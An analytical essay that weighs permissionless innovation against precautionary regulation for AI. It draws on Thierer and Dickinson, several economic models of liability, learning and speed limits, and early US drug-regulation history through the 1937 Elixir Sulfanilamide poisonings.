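# Permissionless Innovation, Dangerous Technologies and the Comparison with AI

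## The argument from history and the terms it uses

Permissionless innovation is the policy default under which people may develop and sell new technologies without getting official approval first, and governments and courts address any harms afterwards. The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, a family of views on which possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. Most countries apply both, depending on the product. An American company needs government approval to sell a new drug but not to launch a website. Some writers, most of them American, argue that permissionless innovation has the better historical record, and since 2016 some of them have argued that governments should apply it to artificial intelligence too.

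### Two defaults

The best known of these writers is Adam Thierer, who made the case while at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) begins by asking whether the creators of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and release it, and answers that experimentation "should generally be permitted by default". Thierer argues that anyone who wants to stop an invention has to make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm to society, and that other problems can wait until they appear. He defines the precautionary principle as the belief that governments should curtail or disallow an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm to individuals, groups, cultural norms or traditions.

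Few supporters of precaution would accept that definition, since nobody could prove such a thing even about a bicycle. The best-known official version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is much weaker. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Most actual regulation falls between Thierer's two extremes, so an argument that defeats the strict version of precaution may not defeat the moderate versions.

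The positive case for the default is mainly about learning. Thierer (2016), in the expanded edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, takes it from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1988 book *Searching for Safety* attacked what he called "trial without error". If people had to know the results of a thing before trying it, they could never try anything. Old hazards would then remain, because the safer products that would have replaced them would never arrive. People also overlook the harm done when a good product never reaches the market, though they notice the harm done by a bad one. On this view, societies learn about a technology's harms by doing, which means using it more widely. The alternative is learning by waiting, which means relying on time and research without wider use. Learning by doing requires errors that a society can notice and recover from, as Thierer partly concedes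 in the exception described below.

### Degrees of control

There are several degrees of control between leaving a technology alone and forbidding it. The scale here ranks them by what a developer has to do before release.

| Degree of control | What the developer must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Nothing, but must compensate people it has wrongfully harmed | Early passenger elevators |
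| Voluntary standards | Nothing by law; may follow published good practice | The AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
| Notification | Tell an authority, then go ahead unless it steps in | New ingredients in American dietary supplements |
| Prior approval | Wait until an authority has judged the product acceptable | New drugs |
| State monopoly | Work for the state or stay out | Nuclear weapons |
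| Ban | Stay out | Biological weapons |

A technology can be on several steps at once, because the rules for making, owning and using it can differ. Anyone may buy a car, but only people with a licence may drive it on public roads. Some rules fall between steps. Binding technical requirements, such as the rope strengths that American legislatures set for elevators, are stricter than notification but looser than prior approval, because the maker must meet a standard but doesn't need anyone's permission. Recalls belong near liability at the light end, because the authority acts after the product is on sale.

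The word "voluntary" can mislead. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American comic-book publishers adopted a strict content code in 1954, after a Senate hearing on juvenile delinquency. Nobody ordered them to adopt it, but they expected a law if they didn't. The code shaped the industry for decades.

A lighter approach than relying on liability is to exempt companies from some of it. Congress did this in 1996 with Section 230, which shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) says it has likely produced more economic growth than any other provision Congress has enacted in half a century. The commercial internet, the favourite example of permissionless innovation, therefore grew partly under an exemption from the after-the-fact remedies that are supposed to make the approach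 safe.

### Thierer's exception

Thierer insists that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". The question that readers of the first edition asked most was when precaution does make sense, and the 2016 edition has a new section in reply. Precaution might make sense, Thierer writes there, when harm is:

- highly probable
- tangible, meaning physical and not merely psychic
- immediate
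- irreversible
- catastrophic

Thierer argues that precaution generally does not make sense for harms that are highly improbable, intangible, distant or on an unclear timeline, reversible, or mundane. He gives uranium and bazookas as two obvious cases where governments are right to restrict possession. For harms that do warrant precaution, he calls for "at least a light version" of it, and says officials should first compare the costs and benefits of the rule and consider whether something short of regulation would work. He also makes a looser, moral exception for human cloning and genetic experimentation, where he finds the case for prudence easier to make because they touch on what it means to be human.

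Thierer doesn't make clear whether a harm must meet all five criteria. "Highly probable" appears only in his table; the running text lists the other four. He writes of worst cases that "meet those criteria", which suggests that a harm must meet all of them, but a few pages later he writes "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic", with an "or". His own examples fit the strict reading badly. A bazooka in private hands could kill a roomful of people, which is terrible but not a catastrophe for a society, and most bazooka owners would probably never fire one at anybody. A given lump of uranium is also very unlikely to end up in a bomb. If governments are right to restrict both, then either some of the criteria can make up for others or the harm need not be highly probable.

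The probability criterion matters most for rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people comes to a thousand expected deaths. The cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends would include those deaths, even though the risk would not meet a requirement that harm be highly probable. Following that analysis therefore allows more precaution than applying the table literally.

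### The argument in three premises

Neither Thierer nor Dickinson sets out the argument from history as a numbered proof. The following version is a fair reconstruction of what they rely on:

Premise 1: Lightly regulated technologies have turned out well.

Premise 2: Light regulation was a cause of their turning out well.

Premise 3: AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: Governments should regulate AI lightly.

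A list of successes cannot show that lightly regulated technologies turn out well. Showing that requires a sample chosen without regard to outcome, including lightly regulated products that did great damage and tightly controlled ones that did fine. It also requires allowing for survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from cases in which the observers survived or the record was kept. Dickinson's histories show how the evidence can complicate the argument. Printing flourished in England even though the Crown licensed printers, had censors read books before publication, and punished offenders with prison and mutilation.

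The elevator is an even more awkward example. Courts at first governed it mostly through ordinary negligence law, and then, in Dickinson's account, legislatures passed a great many laws. Some look silly now, such as a Minnesota law of 1901 that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson presents the episode as a warning against special laws for new machines. But elevators built up their long safety record with those laws in force, and Dickinson gives no accident figures from before and after them. The laws may have been useless, or they may be part of why elevators are safe. The earlier negligence law wasn't generous to injured people either. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court threw out a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company.

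Testing the causal premise requires comparing the same technology under different rules in two countries, or finding a natural experiment in which a rule change affects some products but not similar ones. Thierer mostly offers a sequence of events. American policymakers chose a hands-off policy for the internet in the 1990s, online business then grew rapidly, and he writes that this "did not happen by accident". But computers were also getting cheaper throughout, and the internet came out of government-funded research.

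Thierer's 2023 study makes a better comparison, between computing, which was "born free" of any special regulator, and broadcasting, cable and mobile telephony, which were regulated by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Apple and Microsoft launched products without asking permission. An economist who proposed auctioning the radio spectrum at an FCC hearing in 1959 was met with laughter, and the agency did not take up auctions until the 1990s. Thierer grants that nobody can know how much sooner mobile services would have spread if auctions had begun earlier. The industries also differ for reasons unrelated to regulators' attitudes, since radio transmitters interfere with one another and personal computers mostly don't. Still, the comparison is relevant evidence, and it favours Thierer's view that licensing delayed useful products.

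The premise that AI resembles earlier technologies needs evidence about AI itself. After-the-fact regulation works when people can detect harms while they are still small, trace them to a responsible party, and stop or undo them. A technology could share every economic feature of the internet and still not meet one of these conditions. How fast AI changes, how large its harms could be, and whether anybody can recall a model after release are therefore more relevant than the size of the digital economy, which Thierer cites as 10.3 percent of American GDP in 2021.

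### From the internet to AI

Thierer began applying the argument to AI in 2016, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy. He and a Mercatus colleague, Andrea Castillo, recommended the approach the United States had taken to the internet. They accepted that some AI technologies might warrant more regulatory attention if they created substantial risks to the public, but dismissed killer robots as fiction.

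By March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Thierer was objecting to concrete proposals, namely a set of AI principles from the Biden administration, compulsory audits of algorithms, and the European Union's planned AI Act. He based his worry about audits on the history of American environmental impact assessments, which began as documents of a few pages and now average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. Instead of such rules, he proposed voluntary standards, product recalls, existing consumer protection law and the courts. On the scale above, this combines the two lightest steps with some after-the-fact regulation by agencies.

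Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, relies more heavily on the courts. *Law Proofing the Future* defends the common law, the body of general rules on negligence, property, contract and fraud that judges have built up case by case. Dickinson argues that legislators should prefer general rules to rules about particular technologies, admit how little they can foresee, give courts time to fit old principles to new facts, and let innovation go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm. The last recommendation comes directly from Thierer.

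Dickinson applies this to AI. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that defamation law can handle such a case because it has never required a human author. The company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if it learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it. Self-driving cars are harder, since it may be impossible to say which part of a neural network went wrong. For these cases, Dickinson points to *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness. A federal court took a similar approach to software in 2013, when it let claims over sudden acceleration go forward against Toyota although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise bug. Courts could also hold makers strictly liable, meaning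 without proof of fault.

This is a good answer for harms like a defamed mayor or a car crash, where the victim and the company are known and money can at least partly repair the loss. Dickinson's historical examples (printing, magazines, novels, comics, elevators) are similarly mild. None of those technologies could kill thousands of people at once, so we can learn little from them about technologies that could.

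Dickinson and Thierer also disagree about Section 230, which should concern anyone who cites them together. Thierer argues that it made the internet boom possible. Dickinson sees it as an example of what goes wrong when lawmakers abandon general law for a special regime, because it treats online and offline businesses differently. They cannot both be right about whether liability helped or hindered. The question matters for AI because one has to decide whether "light regulation" includes the ordinary duty to pay for harm.

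Part of Dickinson's case does not depend on the three premises. Dickinson argues that legislators lack the scattered local knowledge that good rules require, large companies bend rules to their own advantage, officials enforce them selectively, and statutes become outdated. The main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer on the internet, so that an employee who checked personal email at work was arguably breaking federal law. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in 2021. These arguments would count against a new AI law even if AI had no historical precedent. But they also count against the courts, Dickinson's preferred instrument, which took 25 years after the amendment to settle what the Act meant.

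### The critics

The premise that lightly regulated technologies turned out well has two kinds of critics. Cultural critics such as Neil Postman and Evgeny Morozov, both of whom Thierer answers at length, doubt that technical progress has been as good for people as its promoters believe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom can grant all the benefits and still object. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be a technology that destroys whichever civilisation discovers it. It may be luck that nobody has drawn such a ball yet. This is the more serious objection for AI policy, because one would see a long run of good draws whether or not the urn contains such a ball.

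Dickinson cites a 2024 article by the legal scholar Anu Bradford on the "false choice" between digital regulation and innovation. Bradford attributes Europe's lag behind the United States less to strict technology rules than to fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and greater difficulty attracting foreign talent. If she is right, the transatlantic comparison is much weaker evidence for permissionless innovation than its defenders think.

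Most critics who write about AI deny that it resembles the earlier technologies. Andrew Selbst, another legal scholar whom Dickinson cites, argues that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to prove negligence. His objection concerns how to repair liability, and strict liability might resolve it. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further. They would require developers to justify certain systems before using them, a rule they call "unlawfulness by default" and Thierer singles out as the one to avoid. In *Science* in 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. No lawsuit could compensate for that, so anyone who defends relying on the courts has to show either that the danger is remote or that smaller accidents would give warning of it in time.

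## Theory on when to wait for harm and when to require approval

How people learn about a technology's harms determines whether small accidents give warning of large ones, and whether companies act on that warning depends partly on who pays for the damage. Political scientists and economists have studied both problems since the 1980s, and their models make it fairly clear which assumptions favour waiting for harm and which favour requiring approval.

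### Trial and error and its limits

Thierer takes the case for learning by doing from Aaron Wildavsky, who distinguished two strategies against risk. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harms, while resilience means recovering from harms as they occur and learning from them. Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if officials know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Officials often can't know all this. Resilience requires wealth, knowledge, communications and organisational capacity, which help against dangers that nobody foresaw. Market economies accumulate these fastest, through constant decentralised trial and error, so on this view economic growth is a safety measure. The article cites Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old factory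 worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

The evidence for this is weaker than the logic. Rich countries are healthier than poor ones, and the American death rate from accidents has halved since 1900. But rich countries also tend to have more safety rules, and the same article describes how Congress gave health and safety agencies increasing authority from the late 1950s, so we can't use these figures to separate the effect of wealth from the effect of regulation. The logical point that a safety rule can also harm health still holds. Even so, Wildavsky accepted in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and claimed only that resilience is usually better.

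David Collingridge, a British historian of science, saw a difficulty for both strategies. In a 1980 statement quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he said that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Officials therefore know least when they decide on prior approval, and have least power when they wait to regulate until after harm occurs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only once people have deployed them widely and built other things around them.

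Governments can still control a technology when doing so is costly and slow. Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and freon, and governments eventually forced a switch to alternatives, after the lead had polluted the air and the freon had damaged the ozone layer. Petrol cars are a worse case, because researchers have known for decades that they pollute more than electric cars, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. Collingridge proposed making mistakes less expensive to correct. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling describe them, include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. A government could adopt any of these whether it waits for harm or requires approval first.

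### When liability is too weak

Defenders of permissionless innovation rely on liability to keep companies careful before anyone knows how harmful a product is. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when it does so. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society minimises

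x + p(x) · h

Under liability, the company instead minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that the victims sue and y is the company's assets. It behaves as if the harm were only q times h or y, whichever is smaller. Take a company with assets of $100 million that could do $1 billion of harm and faces a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit. It will take as much care as if the accident would cost $50 million, a twentieth of the true figure. Compulsory insurance could make up for small assets, as far as insurers are willing to go, but it does nothing for victims who can't tell who harmed them.

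In an extension of the model, Shavell adds that liability also fails when the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. An agency that collects accident reports from a whole industry may realise that a material is dangerous before any one manufacturer does. A manufacturer that underestimates the danger will take too little care, even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

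Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator cannot see how risky each company is, so it sets one standard based on the average risk. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company chooses its own level of care based on what it knows about its risks. Shavell concludes that liability alone is best only if victims always sue and companies can always pay. If the incentive from liability is moderately weak, the best policy is to use both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. If that incentive is very weak, adding liability to a well-chosen standard has no benefit. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) also compares administrative costs, which the formal model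 leaves out.

### A worked example

Suppose a new product would yield benefits of 10 a year for the next ten years, after which something better will replace it. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful. If it is, it does total harm of H, the harm appears after one year of use, and the maker then withdraws the product. Testing before release would show with certainty whether the product is harmful, but would take two of the ten years.

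Releasing first gives a 90 percent chance of the full 100 and a 10 percent chance of one year's benefit minus the harm, H, so it is worth 90 + 0.1 × (10 − H). Requiring approval gives a 90 percent chance of eight good years, so it is worth 72. The two policies are worth the same when H is 190. If H is 30, release is worth 88, so the regulator should not require approval. If H is 1,000, release is worth −9, so requiring approval is better.

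The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Release first is better if H is below |
|---|---|
| None | 190 |
| The chance of harm is 1 percent | 1,990 |
| The chance of harm is 50 percent | 30 |
| Testing takes one year | 100 |
| Testing takes five years | 460 |
| Testing catches only half of harmful products | 370 |
| Harm of H recurs each year, and withdrawal takes five years | 46 |
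| Testing postpones the ten years of use without shortening them | 10 |

Slow or unreliable testing, the usual complaint about regulators, favours release. Slow withdrawal, which worried Collingridge, favours approval. If the product won't become obsolete (the last row), two years of testing only delays its benefits, and approval is better unless the harm is very small. Discounting, which the example ignores, would somewhat raise the level of harm at which approval becomes better. If tests miss half of harmful products and H is above 1,450, even approval has a negative expected value, and a third option, a ban, is best.

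Shavell's point about assets also applies here. Suppose H is 1,000 and the maker receives all the benefits but can pay at most 50 in damages. Immediate release is worth 86 to the maker and testing is worth 72, so the maker releases immediately, even though the expected value to society is −9.

Regulators could also allow a pilot, though this is valuable only where a small trial can reveal the large harm. Suppose a tenth of users get the product for the first year, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and everyone gets it after that if nothing bad has happened. If the pilot always reveals a harmful product, this policy is worth 82 − 0.01H, which beats both other policies whenever H is between 100 and 1,000. But if the pilot has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm, most harmful products pass it and do their full damage a year later. The pilot is then worth 82.9 −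 0.1H, which is 8.1 less than immediate release, whatever the size of H.

### Learning by waiting

The best-known economic model in favour of going slowly assumes that people learn about a new technology as time passes, however little they use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that switched cannot switch back. The damage in each affected sector is proportional to the technology's capability.

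Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. If μ is that probability and λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Society should adopt the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, times the discounted damage. The least dangerous sectors should adopt it first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as people become confident.

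In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot return to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability of one falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

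There are two reasons why a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. First, damage rises with capability, so faster growth makes the eventual disaster worse. Second, delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit, because when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the total comes in later decades. In the early years, faster growth can still justify more adoption, because the gap between the new technology and the old one opens up sooner. The case for slower adoption also requires that damage exceed the benefits in the sectors concerned. Where it doesn't, faster growth can call for faster adoption.

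The 60-year figure is not a guide to policy. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters, and they stress how uncertain all the parameters are. Delay does little harm here because the technology lasts forever, as in the last row of the table above. Waiting does much more harm when people will die this year without a new drug.

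The model is more persuasive about private incentives. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and they may adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A cruder rule bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the rest unrestricted. In the model, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation if companies bear less than the full damage in every sector.

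### Learning by doing

The assumption that people learn without using the technology does much of the work. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replaced it with the opposite one. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, supposes that harm can come to light only through use, and that the chance of seeing it equals the share of the economy that has adopted. If μ is the prior probability that the technology is harmful, x is the share that adopts, and no harm appears, the new probability is

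μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)]

With a prior of 0.3 and half the sectors adopting, the probability that a technology is harmful when no harm has been seen is about 0.18. Out of 100 technologies, 30 are harmful, and 15 of those show visible harm. The other 15 are among the 85 technologies with no visible harm, so about 18 percent of those are harmful.

Early adoption now has value beyond its immediate benefits because it produces information. Suppose that a technology yields 10 in each of two periods but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 40 in each period. Adopting it everywhere loses 2 on average in the first period, after which everyone knows whether it is harmful. If people can abandon a harmful technology, the second period is worth 7 on average, for a total gain of 5. If they cannot, the average loss over both periods is 4.

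When adoption is irreversible, even Gans's model gives reasons for caution. A regulator who expects the technology to be good on balance should slow adoption to learn more before everyone is committed. A slightly pessimistic regulator may still want to allow limited use. With a 26 percent chance of harm in the example just given, letting half the economy adopt first is worth 1.35, while full adoption loses 0.8.

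Neither assumption about learning is right for every technology. Gans himself thinks laboratory testing works for products that behave in the world much as they do in the test, such as many drugs and building materials. It works badly when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour, as with a social media algorithm.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares policies for two rival technologies, either of which researchers can improve and either of which may prove harmful. When the first one proves harmful, the regulator can ban research on it, ban its use, tax its use, or hold its users and makers liable. Liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as the ban on use, and the research ban does worst.

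The reasoning depends on the possibility that further research may make the harmful technology good enough to be worth its harm. Bans remove that possibility. A tax equal to the harm drives people away from the old version but lets them use the improved one. It also drives some of them to the rival technology, which the regulator doesn't tax and whose dangers nobody knows yet. Liability covers the rival too, because its users expect to pay if it proves harmful. Unlike a ban on use, a ban on research lets people keep using the harmful version but stops anyone from improving it.

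This is a good argument for choosing liability from the policies Gans considers, but it supports permissionless innovation less than it may seem to. In the main comparison, the regulator bans a technology only after evidence of harm appears, so the ranking compares kinds of after-the-fact regulation and provides little evidence about prior approval. Gans also assumes that the probability of harm is at most one half and that the harm is at most twice the value of one step of technical progress. Together these assumptions ensure that the first release's expected benefits are at least as large as its expected harm, so releasing first is right in the model by assumption.

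The bound on harm also matters later, because if the harm is larger than two steps of progress, no improvement available in the model makes a harmful technology worth using. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is then stronger. Large harm also raises Shavell's problem again, since an injurer cannot pay more than it has. Gans caps damages at the gains the technology produces and lets courts draw on the gains of both makers and users, but grants that real courts may be able to draw on only one group's gains. Liability can also discourage useful inventions, as it seems to have done with medical implants.

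The updating formula also assumes that the technology stays the same. The fall from 30 to 18 percent applies only to the version that people used. If its maker replaces that version with a more capable one, and the upgrade has a 15 percent chance of making a harmless product harmful, the probability of harm returns to 30 percent. The formula further assumes that harm appears quickly. If slow or hidden harm halves the chance of detection, adoption by half the sectors reduces the probability only to about 24 percent.

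### Limits on speed and on risk

A regulator may not know how people will learn about a technology, or whether they will learn at all. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo of MIT, looks for rules that hold up in the worst case. It studies a developer who learns privately and is keener to continue than society would be, for instance because others bear part of the harm. Each period without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident. This "weak optimism", as the paper calls it, can keep development going past the point where a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Without a hard limit, the result for society can be arbitrarily bad. The danger is greatest where harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because even a dangerous technology would then be expected to go long periods without a disaster.

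The proposed solution is a fixed fee and a hard quota. The developer pays nothing more for continuing below the quota, so it has a strong reason to stop if it discovers a danger. It must stop at the quota, even if it has become confident that the technology is safe. The regulator can change the quota as it learns more.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back down. Information comes both from wider use (learning by doing) and from the passage of time (learning by waiting). The regulator knows no more than the company and perhaps much less. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns, gives the best guarantee over all the ways the company might be learning.

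To find the cap, imagine that the regulator ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and ask how fast it would go. The cap follows that path. A company that wants to go faster runs into the cap. A company that chooses to go slower, perhaps because it has noticed something worrying, does society no harm on average, because a technology that cannot shrink is one where holding back preserves a choice. The worst case is a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes as fast as it may, and the regulator has already planned for that. The speed limit is also the only rule with this double guarantee, against both unknown learning and unknown motives, that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. (This part of the proof requires a finite number of possible technology levels.)

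Prior approval amounts to a cap of zero until the regulator is satisfied, and permissionless innovation amounts to a cap too high to have any effect. Either could be the right speed limit for some beliefs about a technology, so the model doesn't prove that speed limits should be strict. The model also assumes irreversibility. If companies could easily scale a technology back, holding it down early would be worth less. A regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which may be the hardest part in practice.

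Delay may also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension of their model, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, focuses on it. In Gan's model (not to be confused with Gans's), an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and research on safety. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

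Nobody knows whether the regulator can keep both promises, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator permits a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no allocation of computing power can satisfy both limits.

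One policy that can satisfy them is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path after a delay. Because computing power keeps growing, the delayed company needs a smaller share of it for capability research. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The 75 percent is an illustrative judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fits other parts of the scenario to the group's judgments, so the 8 percent is no more reliable than those judgments.

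Gan distinguishes between two kinds of danger, and the distinction does not depend on those numbers. One kind builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, while the other comes from each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Going slowly without doing more safety research leaves the danger of each step unchanged and adds months of exposure, so total risk goes up. A low monthly cap on risk can also allow a high total risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company that ran at a cap of 1 percent a month for 30 months would have about a 26 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

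### Why a weak rule can be worse than none

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how light regulation, chosen as a compromise when the right degree of control is unclear, can backfire. In the model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and decides how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer still. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

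In a simple case, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without rules, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches a safety level of 1. If the regulator requires the specialist alone to bring the product to 0.9, the developer can add nothing because the specialist must do the work, and the developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The specialist adds only the required 0.9, so the rule lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.9.

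Regulating both companies can leave each better off than no regulation. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84, up from 0.75 without regulation. Each had been adding too little because half the revenue from its effort went to the other. The two requirements commit both companies to more effort than either would choose on its own.

How often this happens in practice is an empirical question. The model assumes that customers pay for safety, which they may not do when the victims are strangers, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. But Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect under a wide range of conditions, provided that the developer would have invested in safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit. This effect is a serious objection to regulating only the uses of AI and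 not the underlying models, at least where the required standard is lower than the companies would have reached on their own.

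## The history of drug regulation in the United States

Medicines are a good test of these models because American law on new drugs changed in large steps, and something went badly wrong under each of the first two versions. Between 1906 and 1962, Congress went from requiring no check before a drug was sold to requiring full approval first. The agency in charge has been called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1930.

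| | 1906 Act | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker had to show before sale | Nothing | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| What happened if the agency did nothing | The drug stayed on sale | The drug could go on sale after 60 days | The drug stayed off the market |
| Who had to prove the case | The government | The maker | The maker |

### Honest labels and no tests

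The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from trade between states. Drugs had to meet standards of strength and purity, but makers did not have to send the government any information before sale (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Officials who wanted a drug off the market had to prove that its label was false and misleading.

The government struggled to stop false claims about medicines under the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. In 1910 it seized a large stock of a worthless product called Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller meant to defraud, so officials had to show that the seller knew the product was useless. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman from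 Pittsburgh, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. When the government took him to court, it produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract, but the jury found for Barlett.

In *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, the FDA credits the Act with leading many makers of patent medicines to remove narcotics from their products, because they would otherwise have had to declare them on the label. Disclosure works when buyers understand what they are reading, but it did much less about dinitrophenol, a slimming drug that raised the metabolic rate to dangerous levels and caused many deaths and injuries. The agency began investigating the drug in 1934 but could not seize it because no law required drugs to be safe, so it could only post warnings.

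### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Good drugs also arrived under this regime. Sulfanilamide, which came out of German research in the 1930s, was highly effective against streptococcal infections. Merck, Squibb and Eli Lilly were among the companies that began making it, and none of them needed permission.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide in liquid form. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. Elixir Sulfanilamide was 72 percent diethylene glycol, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013). The company's laboratory checked the elixir's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and approved it.

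Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) describes victims, many of them children with sore throats, who were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and several medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic. Akst counts 105 deaths (71 adults and 34 children), while Meadows counts 107.

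The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard three days later and put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, without warning that it could kill. Inspectors went through thousands of order slips and questioned the firm's 200 salesmen. One woman told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but he found it unbroken in an alley, where she had thrown it from a window.

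Officials, doctors and pharmacists recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Akst reports that the recovery saved as many as 4,000 lives, which is roughly how many people would have died if the recovered elixir had killed as many per gallon as the rest did.

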